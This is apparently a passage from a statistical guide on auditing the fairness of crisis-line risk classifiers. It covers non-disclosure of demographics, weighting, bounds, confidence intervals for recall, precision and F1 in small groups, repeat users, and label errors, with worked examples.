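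*Individuals who text crisis text line* (Pisani, Gould and colleagues, 2022) is a later and more thorough study of the same service. It covers 380,850 texters, of whom 22.5% answered at least the first survey question and only 71,125, or 19%, reached and answered the question on gender. The researchers compared responders with non-responders on 237 variables, including counselors' risk ratings, issue tags, time of day and features of the language, and found a standardised difference above 0.20 on 21 of them. They also note that Crisis Text Line does not send the survey to texters for whom it called the emergency services. These cases make up less than 1% of conversations, but they include many of those in which a missed warning would do the most harm.

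It is harder to find out whether some groups answer more often than others, since that requires knowing the groups of people who didn't answer. Liu, Peach and colleagues (2021), in *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale*, tried this at Shout, a British text line where 13.75% of conversations had a completed survey. They trained models to predict three attributes from the conversation and applied them to the whole data set:

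| Attribute | Share in survey | Predicted share of all texters | Survey completion this would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 13 or under | 6.63% | 4.35% | 21% |
| Non-binary or transgender | 4.94% | 1.60% | 42% |
| Autism diagnosis | 6.18% | 1.28% | 66% |

The last column is the overall completion rate multiplied by the ratio of the two shares. Its estimate that two in three autistic texters completed the survey seems implausibly high, since only about one in seven texters did so overall. The model relied heavily on words such as "autistic" and "aspergers", so it probably missed autistic people who never mentioned their diagnosis. The predictions are imperfect proxies, so the safest conclusion is that these groups may be over-represented in the survey by an unknown amount.

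Studies that already had demographic data on non-respondents differ on whether white people respond more, so an auditor can't assume that minorities always answer less. In *Predictors of Participation in a Perinatal Text Message Screening Protocol*, 64.7% of respondents were white, against 40.6% of non-respondents. In *Youth Perspectives on the Recommended Age of Mobile Phone Adoption*, which used a text-message survey of young people, 70.8% of respondents were white, against 82.5% of non-respondents. In the same study, 63.8% of respondents were female, against 43.7% of non-respondents. In the survey behind *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, people whose gender was neither man nor woman were less likely than others to skip questions, as were people who had harmed themselves.

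Users who answer may differ from those who do not in ways that affect a classifier's performance, even when their demographics match. At a digital mental health service for children, 52 of 213 eligible members answered a survey, and *Satisfaction, Perceived Usefulness, and Therapeutic Alliance as Correlates of Participant Engagement* reports no significant demographic differences between them and the rest, though a test with only 52 respondents could have missed sizeable differences. The non-respondents had completed significantly fewer sessions. If people who drop out early also write shorter or vaguer messages, a classifier could perform worse on them in every demographic group.

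### Weighting the conversations of disclosers

If disclosers differ from non-disclosers in something the service has recorded, the auditor can use inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to the kinds of conversation in which fewer users answer. Suppose the difference in recall at the example service comes from conversation length. Half of the 10,000 positives are long conversations and half are short, and the classifier catches 86% of the long ones and 74% of the short ones. Users answered the form in 18% of the long conversations but only 2% of the short ones, perhaps because people who leave early never reach it.

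The weight of each conversation is 1 divided by the disclosure rate for conversations of its kind. One short conversation with an answer stands for 50 short conversations, and one long conversation for 5.56 long ones. The calculation for group B, which has 50 positives from disclosers, goes as follows:

| | Long | Short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positives | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Positives with an answer | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
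| Disclosure rate | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Weight | 5.56 | 50 | |
| Group B: positives with an answer | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Group B: of these, caught | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Group B: weighted positives | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Group B: weighted positives caught | 222 | 100 | 322 |

Without weights, the group's recall is 42 out of 50, or 0.84. With weights it is 322 out of 500, or 0.64.

The auditor can test the weights on all disclosers together, because recall for all 10,000 positives is known to be 0.80. The disclosers' recall is 0.85 without weights and 0.80 with them, so the weighted figure matches. If it had not matched, length alone would not explain why disclosers differ, and the auditor would need other variables.

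Passing this test does not guarantee that the result for group B is correct. The method assumes that, among conversations of the same length, disclosure is unrelated to the user's group and to whether the classifier catches the conversation. If members of group B who have short conversations and skip the form differ from those who have short conversations and fill it in, the weighted sample will misrepresent group B. The method also needs some users of every kind to disclose. Weighting cannot account for the texters to whom Crisis Text Line never sends its survey, because they have no answers to weight.

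Large weights also make the estimate unstable. Half of group B's weighted total comes from five short conversations. If the classifier had missed one more of them, weighted recall would have fallen from 0.64 to 0.54. A standard measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 500² / (45 × 5.56² + 5 × 50²), or 18, so the group's 50 positives give about as precise an estimate as 18 unweighted ones would. Some analysts cap the weights. A cap of 20 raises the effective sample size to 36 and gives a recall of 0.75, but short conversations then count for less than they should.

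The choice of weighting variables can affect a group's score as much as chance does. The auditor knows whether the classifier caught each positive, so the weights could be based on that instead of on length. Users answered in 848 of the 8,000 positives that the classifier caught (10.6%) and in 152 of the 2,000 that it missed (7.6%). With weights of 9.4 for caught positives and 13.2 for missed ones, group B's recall is 0.79 and the effective sample size is 49. This weighting assumes that every group is equally likely to answer among caught positives, and also among missed ones. The same 50 conversations therefore give a recall of 0.84, 0.79 or 0.64, depending on the assumption. An auditor should choose the weights before seeing the group scores and report the unweighted score beside the weighted one.

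With more than two or three variables, each category has too few conversations for reliable counts, so analysts instead use a regression model to estimate each conversation's chance of disclosure. Pisani and colleagues did this with all 237 of their variables and found that the weighted survey results were very close to the unweighted ones. Responders clearly differed from non-responders, but weighting changes an estimate only if the variables that predict who answers also predict the thing being estimated. They estimated texters' demographics, symptoms and sources of help. How often a classifier catches a conversation depends much more directly on the conversation's language and length, so their result is weak evidence that an audit could do without weights. They also warn that unmeasured factors could have influenced who completed the survey.

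### Worst-case bounds

An auditor who doesn't trust any assumption about non-disclosers can calculate the lowest and highest recall consistent with the data. Suppose that 10% of a group's positives come from disclosers and that recall among them is 0.85. If the classifier missed all of the group's other positives, its recall would be 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0, or 0.085. If it caught them all, its recall would be 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 1, or 0.985. Before allowing for chance, the group's true recall must lie between these two figures. The range narrows as disclosure rises, and at 50% disclosure it would be 0.425 to 0.925.

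The service can set a tighter lower bound on recall for its largest groups, because it knows the classifier's overall recall among non-disclosers. If that recall is 0.80, the classifier missed 20 of every 100 positives. If 75 of the 100 belong to one group, that group's recall is lowest when all 20 misses are in it. The classifier would then have caught 55 of the 75, so recall among the group's non-disclosers is at least 0.733. Knowing the overall recall does not raise the lower bound for a group with only one of the 100 positives, because that positive may be among the misses.

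| Group's share of non-disclosers' positives | Possible recall among its non-disclosers | Possible recall in the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.778 to 0.889 | 0.785 to 0.885 |
| 75% | 0.733 to 1 | 0.745 to 0.985 |
| 50% | 0.600 to 1 | 0.625 to 0.985 |
| 30% | 0.333 to 1 | 0.385 to 0.985 |
| 20% or less | 0 to 1 | 0.085 to 0.985 |

The lower bound rises above its minimum only if a group's share is larger than the share of positives the classifier missed. The total adds no information about the small groups that usually prompt an audit.

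Even the bound for the majority depends on group A's share of the positives among non-disclosers, which nobody has observed. Group A supplies 75% of the disclosers' positives, but its share among non-disclosers could differ. If it were 60%, the worst case would be 40 caught out of 60, and the lower bound for the whole group would fall from 0.745 to 0.69. The auditor can't take the share from census data, because people who contact a helpline are not a cross-section of the population. Nearly half of the Crisis Text Line users who stated an orientation were not heterosexual, while Pisani and colleagues cite a figure of about 84% heterosexual for American youth. The auditor should therefore compute the bound for a range of plausible shares and report the lowest.

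### How different would non-disclosers have to be?

Worst-case bounds include implausible cases, such as a classifier that catches 85% of a group's disclosers and none of its non-disclosers. A sensitivity analysis instead calculates how much non-disclosers would have to differ from disclosers to overturn the finding, so the reader can judge whether a difference of that size is plausible.

Suppose that recall among disclosers is 0.85 in group A and 0.70 in group B, and that disclosers supply 10% of the positives in each group. The overall gap disappears if recall among non-disclosers, who supply the other 90%, is about 0.017 higher in group B than in group A (0.10 × 0.15 / 0.90). For instance, recall could be 0.80 among group A's non-disclosers and 0.817 among group B's. Recall would then be 0.05 lower among non-disclosers than disclosers in group A, which is about the difference observed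 across the whole service, but almost 0.12 higher in group B. Without a reason for such a reversal, the gap looks fairly robust to non-response, though with few positives it could still be due to chance.

A finding of no gap is easier to overturn. Suppose recall among disclosers is 0.85 in group A and 0.84 in group B, and non-disclosers account for 90% of the positives in each group. The true gap would be 0.10 if the gap among non-disclosers were only 0.10 larger than the gap among disclosers. Teenagers who hide their orientation both on the form and in their messages could easily produce that difference. In general, the required difference is the true gap minus the gap among disclosers, divided by the share of positives that come from non-disclosers. If that share were half, the required difference would be 0.18.

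The auditor should write down beforehand which differences between users who disclose their demographics and users who do not would count as plausible. The observed difference across all users is a good starting point, but the difference within a small group can be larger, so it makes sense to also try two or three times the overall figure.

### Research on missingness that depends on the group

Computer scientists have begun to study this problem, mostly to train fairer models. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods for data with no demographics from methods for data with some demographics missing. They say people withhold answers because they fear discrimination, worry about privacy or feel the question is irrelevant. These reasons would affect some groups more than others, and fear of discrimination could well be strongest in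 the groups for which a classifier works worst.

Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics*, model how a person's recorded answer depends on their group. They treat the true group as hidden and the recorded answer as a separate variable, which can be the true group, a wrong group or blank. The model learns the probability of each outcome for each group while learning to predict the hidden group from the rest of the data. Swapping "male" and "female" throughout would fit the data just as well, so they supply a starting assumption about these probabilities. In their illustration, a man records "male" with probability 0.5, records "female" with probability 0.1 and leaves the answer blank with probability 0.4.

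A service that knows only its own forms has little basis for assuming a disclosure rate for each group, because the number of blank forms reveals only the average rate. The audit's results will partly reflect the rates the service chose. Experiments that hide known demographic labels don't solve this problem either. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) hid labels from bias-mitigation methods, both at random and more often in some groups, but kept them all for the evaluation.

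### Asking a random sample of non-disclosers again

The most reliable remedy is to get answers from some non-disclosers. The service draws a random sample of them and tries hard to reach them, with a personal message, a single short question and perhaps a small payment. To estimate recall, it needs to sample only positives. The example service could draw 1,000 of the 9,000 positives that came from non-disclosers. If all these users replied, the service could weight each of their conversations by nine and each discloser's conversation by one, and the combined recall for every group would be free of non-response bias. If group C also makes up 1% of non-disclosers, it would have about 20 positives instead of ten.

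Not everyone will reply, but a partial response still helps a great deal. Suppose that 60% of the sampled members of a group reply and that recall among them is 0.78. This leaves 36% of the group's positives unrepresented, and the worst-case range for the group's recall narrows from 0.085–0.985 to 0.51–0.87, before allowing for chance. A thousand replies to a persistent follow-up are more useful here than several thousand extra answers to the ordinary form, because those would come from the sort of people who already answer it.

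A crisis line has to be careful with follow-up surveys, because a parent may read a text about sexual orientation that arrives the next morning, and someone who was suicidal the night before may need a clinician's call more than a survey. The service should ask during the conversation whether it may get in touch again, though the people who agree will not be a random sample. If follow-up is too risky, counsellors can ask a random few percent of users one demographic question at a calm point in the conversation. Because these users are chosen at random, the auditor can compare them with those who disclose on the usual form and see how far the form distorts the scores. Users who leave before counsellors can ask will still be missing, but the service can count them.

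## Measuring precision, recall and F1 in a small group

The example service has 100 labelled conversations from disclosers in group C. Suppose the classifier catches 7 of the 10 positives, misses 3 and raises 4 false alarms in the other 90 conversations. Recall is 0.70 (7 of 10), precision is 0.64 (7 of 11) and F1 is 0.67. Even if disclosers were a random sample of the group, another 100 conversations would give somewhat different scores. The auditor therefore has to estimate how far these scores could be from the group's true scores by chance alone.

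### Which conversations count

Recall depends on the 10 positives and precision on the 11 flagged conversations. The remaining 86, which neither the labellers nor the classifier marked as risk, affect neither score. Even a large group can therefore provide almost no data on recall if it has few positives.

Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, used hospital records to predict which outpatient visits would be followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. Their models used diagnoses, prescriptions and questionnaire scores instead of messages, but precision, recall and F1 are calculated the same way. The primary-care test set had 3,698 visits by Black patients but only one Black patient with a suicide attempt, so recall for this group could only be 0 or 1. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Intersectionality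 Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that single scores are meaningless for groups this small.

Josselyn and colleagues report that recall was zero for Black patients in some of their tests and call this unfair treatment, although they also warn that the numbers are small. One of the models they compared by race caught 44% of all positives in primary care. If its recall were the same for Black patients and there were only one positive case among them, it would still have a 56% chance of missing that case and scoring zero. The 3,698 visits are plenty for measuring the false positive rate, since nearly all are negatives.

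Precision can also be based on too little data. One neural network in the study, tested on 112,545 primary-care visits, had a precision of 0.14, with an interval from 0 to 0.50, and a recall of 0.01. Those figures are consistent with about seven flags, one of them correct. A combination of several models flagged no primary-care visits, so its precision was undefined, and the results table has a dash instead of a value.

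### An interval for recall or precision

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a proportion such as recall, a good choice is the Wilson interval. If the classifier catches x of n positives and z is 1.96, the interval is the centre plus or minus the half-width:

centre = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4) / (n + z²)

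z² is 3.84, so for 7 out of 10 the centre of the interval is 8.92 / 13.84, or 0.644. The half-width is 1.96 × √(2.1 + 0.96) / 13.84, or 0.248. The interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.89.

The formula's interval contains every true recall for which the observed count is within 1.96 standard deviations of the average count. If the true recall were 0.40, the classifier would catch four of ten positives on average, with a standard deviation of 1.55. The observed count of seven is 1.94 standard deviations above that average, so 0.40 is inside the interval. If the true recall were 0.39, seven would be 2.01 standard deviations above the average, so 0.39 is outside it.

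Two other intervals are common. The simple normal interval, also called the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed recall. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly and contains the true value at least 95% of the time.

| Positives caught | Recall | Wilson | Exact | Simple normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.89 | 0.35 to 0.93 | 0.42 to 0.98 |
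| 40 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.66 to 0.90 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| 600 of 750 | 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.69 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.79 | 0 to 0.98 | 0 to 0 |

The choice of interval formula doesn't matter with 750 positives, but with ten the simple normal interval is too narrow, and it shrinks to a single point when the classifier catches all of them. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) measured how often each method's interval contains the true value in simulated data. With ten positives and a true recall of 0.95, the simple normal interval contained the true recall only 40% of the time, because the classifier has a 60% chance of catching all ten, and the interval from 1 to 1 then misses 0.95.

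Statisticians disagree mildly about which of the better intervals to use, but the choice matters far less than the number of positives. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends Wilson or a Bayesian alternative for small samples. Anglin prefers the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the simple formula. For 7 out of 10 it gives 0.39 to 0.89, almost the same as Wilson. In Anglin's simulations, the Wilson interval contained the true value at least 89% of the time. An auditor who needs at least 95% coverage in every case can use the exact interval, which is wider.

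Given this interval, the classifier may miss more than half of group C's positives, or it may do better for group C than for the majority. The same formula gives an interval from 0.35 to 0.85 for the group's precision of 7 out of 11. If each patient counts once, a classifier that identified nine of the twelve Black patients with a suicide attempt in Josselyn and colleagues' mental-health test set would have a recall of 0.75, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.91. These intervals account only for chance, not for differences between users who disclose their demographics and users who don't.

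### When the classifier catches everything, or there is nothing to catch

Finding no missed cases in a small group is weak evidence that the classifier works well for that group. If the classifier catches all n positives in a group, the lower end of the Wilson interval for recall is n / (n + 3.84), which is 0.72 for ten positives. The group needs 35 positives before the lower end reaches 0.90.

The same applies when the classifier finds no positives. A tree-based model that Josselyn and colleagues trained on mental-health visits missed all 151 primary-care positives, and they report an interval from 0.00 to 0.00. The Wilson interval goes from 0 to about 0.025, so the model's true recall could be slightly above zero, though still terrible.

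If a group has no positives, its recall is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. The auditor should leave the recall cell blank and state that there were no positives, because the classifier's true recall for the group could be anything from 0 to 1. Some software fills in a zero by default, and that zero can end up in a chart or an average. The auditor can still report the group's false positive rate.

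### Intervals for F1

F1 isn't a proportion, because it counts each true positive twice. It equals 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives). Group C has seven true positives, four false positives and three false negatives, so its F1 is 14 / (14 + 4 + 3), or 14/21, but those three cells contain only 14 conversations. Treating the score as 14 successes in 21 trials would give a Wilson interval from 0.45 to 0.83, which is too narrow.

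In *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023) count each true positive once instead of twice. For group C, this gives 7 out of 14, the share of true positives among all conversations that either the labellers or the classifier marked as risk. They call this share F*, and F1 equals 2F* / (1 + F*). Because F* is a real proportion, the auditor can compute a Wilson interval for it, and because F1 always rises with F*, converting both ends gives an interval for F1. For group C, F* runs from 0.27 to 0.73, and F1 from 0.42 to 0.85. In their simulations, the method worked well for test sets of 25 documents, of which 15 to 24 counted towards F1 on average, compared with 14 in group C.

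The bootstrap is a more general method that works for almost any score. The auditor draws 100 conversations at random from the group's 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. The auditor then computes F1 on that sample and repeats the process a few thousand times. The range containing the middle 95% of the F1 values is called a percentile bootstrap interval.

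This method gives misleading intervals when a group has very few positives, because it only resamples conversations the auditor already has. If the classifier caught all ten of a group's positives, no resample can contain a missed one, so recall is 1 in every resample. If the group has a single positive, about 37% of resamples contain no positives, so their recall is undefined. If the auditor discards those resamples, the rest all have the same recall, and the interval is a single point.

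*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) describes a related problem. When the auditor resamples the whole data set, some resamples may contain nobody from a small subgroup. Resampling each group separately avoids this, but it doesn't give the group any more positives.

Anglin tested the percentile bootstrap for F1 at 10% prevalence. With 30 to 100 texts (about three to ten positives), the intervals rarely contained the true F1 even 90% of the time. With 100 to 300 texts, they often did so less than 95% of the time. Anglin's remedy is to add one invented text to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix before resampling, so that every resample can contain both successes and errors. With this change, coverage was almost always about 95%.

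BCa, a bias-corrected version of the bootstrap, is another option. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) reports that BCa intervals covered the true value more often than percentile intervals for two summary scores, AUC and average precision. But Anglin found BCa unreliable for proportions of 0.90 with fewer than 50 cases, so it does not solve the problem for a group like C.

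*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a Bayesian model instead. The model treats the true shares of the four cells as unknown and starts by assuming that every combination of shares is equally likely. Updating this assumption with the observed counts gives a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. Its parameters are the four counts with one added to each, which for group C gives 8 for true positives, 5 for false positives, 4 for false negatives and 87 for true negatives. The auditor draws several thousand sets of shares from this distribution, computes F1 for each and takes the middle 95% of the F1 values, which here runs from about 0.40 to 0.82.

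In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, these intervals contained the true F1 at close to the stated rate, while bootstrap intervals contained it too rarely. Their main comparison favored the Bayesian model, because the true shares came from the same distribution the model assumes. But Anglin's bootstrap, which also adds one to each cell, did well at the more realistic prevalence of 10%. Any of the three methods is good enough for an audit, and Lam and colleagues' method can be done with just a calculator.

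An auditor with a small group needs to know how much its score would change with different test users, so the auditor also has to resample the test users. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) trained depression classifiers on two sets of Twitter users and compared F1 by inferred gender and ethnicity. It resampled the training users 100 times and retrained the classifier each time. In the smaller data set, F1 for women of colour was 0.41 ± 0.013, the lowest of the four groups. In the larger one, it was 0.91 ± 0.003, the highest, and men of colour had the lowest score, at 0.45. The narrow intervals show how stable the average score was when the training data changed, but not how much it would change with different test users.

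### When prevalence differs between groups

Even with unlimited data, F1 can show a gap between two groups whose conversations the classifier handles equally well. Suppose that recall is 0.85 and the false positive rate is 0.05 in every group, and only the prevalence changes:

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.61 |
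| 1% | 0.15 | 0.25 |

F1 falls from 0.83 at 20% prevalence to 0.61 at 5%, and precision can be very low when the outcome is very rare. One of Josselyn and colleagues' models flagged 91% of the positives in the mental-health test set and only about 1% of the negatives, but its precision was 0.14. Only 249 of the 151,819 visits were positives, so the model produced roughly six false alarms for every correct flag.

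This also means an F1 score from a balanced test set does not apply to the service's real conversations. Aguirre and colleagues used equal numbers of depressed users and controls, although they put the true rate of depression at about one in ten. With the recall and false positive rate in the table, F1 would be 0.89 on a balanced test set like theirs and 0.74 if one user in ten were depressed.

When prevalence differs between groups, the auditor should compare recall and the false positive rate. Neither changes merely because a group has more or fewer positives, whereas F1 can. A gap in recall means the classifier missed a larger share of one group's positives, though the cause may be that the group has more borderline cases.

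A gap in precision still matters to users. If a flag sometimes leads to a call to the emergency services, a larger share of those calls will be unnecessary in a low-prevalence group. The auditor can report precision at each group's actual prevalence and also calculate it at a common prevalence π, where it equals recall × π / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π)). Any gap that remains comes from differences in recall or false positive rate.

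For a small group, the recalculated precision will be uncertain too. Group C's false positive rate is 4 out of 90, or 0.04, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.11. Although the interval spans only 0.09, its upper end is about six times its lower end. At 10% prevalence and a recall of 0.70, precision would be 0.82 if the false positive rate were at the lower end and 0.42 if it were at the upper end. Allowing for the uncertainty in recall would widen this range further.

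### Averages across many labels

A service that tags conversations with many topics gets a separate precision, recall and F1 for each label. Three kinds of average are common:

- *Micro-averaging* adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives across all labels and computes one score from the totals.
- *Macro-averaging* computes the score for each label separately and takes the plain average, so every label has the same weight.
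- *Per-conversation averaging* computes the score within each conversation, across the labels that apply to it, and then averages over conversations.

All three can hide a complete failure on a rare, serious label. Suppose a group has 100 conversations, each with exactly one of 19 everyday topics, and five of them also carry the label "abuse". The classifier finds every topic but misses abuse all five times:

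| Average recall | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | 100 of 105 labels found | 0.95 |
| Macro | 19 labels at 1 and one at 0 | 0.95 |
| Per conversation | 95 conversations at 1 and five at 0.5 | 0.975 |

If the classifier found every case of abuse in the comparison group, its average recall there would be 1 by every method. The auditor would then see a gap of 0.05 or less between that group and one in which the classifier finds no abuse. Per-conversation averaging shows the smallest gap because each of the five conversations gets half credit for its everyday topic.

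Micro-averages can also differ between groups when the classifier performs equally well on each label in both. Suppose that recall is 0.90 for "relationships" and 0.60 for "eating disorders" in both groups. If 80% of the first group's labels are relationships and 20% are eating disorders, its micro-averaged recall is 0.84. If the proportions are reversed in the second group, its micro-averaged recall is 0.66, because its users write more often about the harder topic. Those users still get a worse service overall, so the difference is worth reporting, but the remedy is to improve recall on eating disorders for everyone.

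Macro-averages avoid this problem, since both groups would score 0.75, but they are unstable in small groups. If the service uses 20 labels and "abuse" has only one positive in a group, missing that conversation lowers the group's macro-averaged recall by 0.05. Recall is undefined for a label with no positives, so the auditor must leave that label out of the average. The averages for two groups may then cover different labels, which makes them impossible to compare directly. The auditor can fix this by averaging only over labels that have enough positives in every group, but this excludes the rare labels.

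The auditor should choose the labels that matter most for safety before looking at the scores, and report each one separately with its count and interval. The averages can summarise the rest. To get an interval for an average, the auditor should bootstrap whole conversations, keeping all their labels together, because a text that is hard to classify for one label is often hard for others too.

### Several conversations from one user

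The Wilson formula assumes that each positive is an independent test of the classifier. But someone who contacts a crisis line ten times will use similar words each time, so a classifier that misses the first conversation will probably miss several others. Ten positives from one user therefore give less information about the group than ten positives from ten users.

The usual measure of similarity is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which here is the share of the variation in the classifier's success that comes from differences between users. It is 0 if knowing the user doesn't help predict whether the classifier succeeds, and 1 if the classifier always succeeds or always fails with a given user. If each user contributes B conversations, the design effect is 1 + ρ × (B − 1). The auditor divides the number of conversations by the design effect to get the effective sample size. For recall, B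 is the number of positive conversations per user, and for precision it is the number of flagged conversations per user.

Suppose group B's 50 positives come from ten users with five each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.4, so the effective sample size is 50 / 1.4, or about 36. If the classifier caught 40 of the 50, the interval for recall widens from 0.67–0.89 to 0.64–0.90. Anglin also recommends correcting for the small number of users by multiplying the effective sample size by (1.96 / t)², where t is the corresponding value of Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of users. For ten users, t is 2.26, which reduces the effective sample size to 27 and widens the interval to 0.62–0.91.

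Crisis lines often have a few people who write very frequently, which reduces the effective sample size further. Suppose that one user supplies 30 of the 50 positives and 20 others supply one each. When users contribute such different numbers, B should be the sum of the squared counts divided by the sum of the counts, which is 920 / 50, or 18.4. The design effect is then 2.74 and the effective sample size is 18, almost two thirds lower than the actual 50. Using the average of 2.4 positives per user as B would wrongly give an effective sample size of 44.

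An interval that ignores repeated texts from the same person can miss the true score much more often than it should. Anglin simulated 5 to 50 people who each wrote about 30 texts, with a true score of 0.90 and an intraclass correlation of about 0.11. The ordinary Agresti–Coull interval contained the true score only about 65% of the time. With both corrections, the Agresti–Coull and Wilson intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. Correcting the simple normal interval was not enough, as Bowyer and colleagues also found.

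A small group has too few users to estimate ρ well, and Anglin notes that researchers have not published typical values. The auditor can estimate ρ from all users with several positives and apply it to every group, then try twice that value. For F1, the auditor can bootstrap by user, keeping each user's conversations together. If the service can't link conversations from the same user, it can't make these corrections and should report its interval widths as minimums.

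The same effective-sample-size method gives a rough interval for a weighted score. Group B's weighted recall of 0.64, with an effective sample size of 18, has a Wilson interval from about 0.41 to 0.82.

Repeat users can also raise the score itself. Josselyn and colleagues counted visits and assigned them to training and test sets without keeping each patient's visits together. A patient who came six times in the 90 days before a suicide attempt would supply six positives, which could be split between the two sets. The model could then do well partly because it had learned from the same patient's records. Anglin recommends putting all of a person's texts in the same set if the classifier will later be used on new people. That is the right way to split a crisis line's data, since many of its users are new.

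### When the reference labels are wrong

The formulas so far assume that the reference labels are correct. If labellers make more mistakes with one group's messages than with another's, the auditor can find a gap that doesn't exist or miss a real one, and a larger sample will not correct this error.

Take a group with 1,000 conversations, of which 100 truly involve suicide risk. The classifier flags 80 of these and 45 of the other 900, so its true recall is 0.80 and its true precision is 0.64. The measured scores depend on the labellers:

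| What the labellers do | Labelled as risk | Of these, flagged | Measured recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything correctly | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Miss 20 risk cases at random | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Label 27 harmless conversations as risk, at random | 127 | 81 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Miss the same 20 cases as the classifier | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

In the second row, the labellers miss a fifth of the true cases, but recall does not change because the classifier flags the same share of the cases they find as of the cases they miss. Precision drops because 16 correct flags now count as false alarms.

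The third row shows a much less obvious problem, in which the labellers wrongly mark only 27 (3%) of the harmless conversations as positive, perhaps because they take a group's slang or dark humour literally. Because harmless conversations are common, those 27 make up more than a fifth of the labelled positives. The classifier correctly leaves almost all of them unflagged, but each one it leaves unflagged counts as a missed case. If the labels for the comparison group are correct, the auditor will report a recall gap of 0.16 caused entirely by the labellers' mistakes.

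The last row is the most dangerous. A classifier trained on the same people's labels is likely to share their mistakes, and positive cases that both miss are counted as negatives. If the classifier's true recall in this group were 0.60 and the labellers missed the same 40 cases, measured recall would be 1.00. The only visible sign would be a lower prevalence, 6% instead of 10%, which the auditor might mistake for good news about the group.

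Labels that come from records instead of human readers can have the same fault. Josselyn and colleagues identify suicide attempts by diagnosis codes for intentional self-harm, so an attempt counts as a negative if the patient never sought treatment or the doctor recorded an accident. Aguirre and colleagues classify Twitter users as depressed if they wrote that they had a diagnosis. The controls may therefore include people with depression who never mentioned it, and Aguirre and colleagues note that cultural attitudes affect how openly people discuss mental health. Both sets of labels could be less accurate for some groups than for others.

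A second team can remedy this by labelling some of each group's conversations without seeing the first labels or the classifier's output. The team should include people who know how members of each group write. It must also read conversations that neither the first labellers nor the classifier marked as risk, since any cases that both missed will be among them. A random sample is enough for a large group, but Group C has only 100 conversations, so the team can read all of them. The auditor then recomputes the scores with the corrected labels and reports how often the two teams disagreed in each group.

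If the two teams can't agree on who is right, the auditor can measure agreement without treating either side's labels as the truth. Anglin suggests positive agreement, which is twice the number of conversations both sides marked, divided by the sum of the numbers each side marked. Between a labeller and a classifier, positive agreement equals F1. Swapping the labeller and the classifier swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so F1 can't show which of them made the mistakes.

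## Testing for a gap and planning the sample

An audit can compare dozens of scores between groups, and some differences will be large by chance, so it helps to start from a decision that the results could affect. For example, a crisis line might retrain its classifier, or have staff read more of the unflagged messages, if recall for suicide risk were much lower for transgender users. Before seeing any scores, the auditor should write down which metric the decision will depend on, which group to compare with, and how large a gap would matter.

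The comparison group can be the largest group, everyone outside the group being tested, or all users together. Comparing with all users makes gaps look smaller, because the average includes the group itself. If a group has 20% of the positives and a recall of 0.65, against 0.85 for everyone else, overall recall is 0.81, and the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16. Himmelreich and colleagues require a minimum score in every group, such as a recall of 0.75, instead of using a comparison group.

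The equivalence margin is the largest gap that the auditor decides in advance to accept. With a margin of 0.05, the auditor accepts that, of every hundred people at risk, up to five more get the slower response than in the comparison group. Margins borrowed from other fields may be too lax. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, mention a common standard under which one group's result must be at least 0.80 times another's. If recall is 0.85 in the comparison group, that standard allows 0.68 in the other group, where the classifier would miss 32% of cases instead of 15%. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, suggest looking at the gap that existed before the organisation introduced the model when choosing a margin. The margin can also differ by direction, since a service may worry less about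 a gap in the small group's favour. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a test with a separate limit for each direction.

### Testing for a difference

The usual test starts from the assumption that recall is the same in both groups. The auditor divides the measured gap by its standard error, which for two groups with n₁ and n₂ positives and recalls p₁ and p₂ is

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

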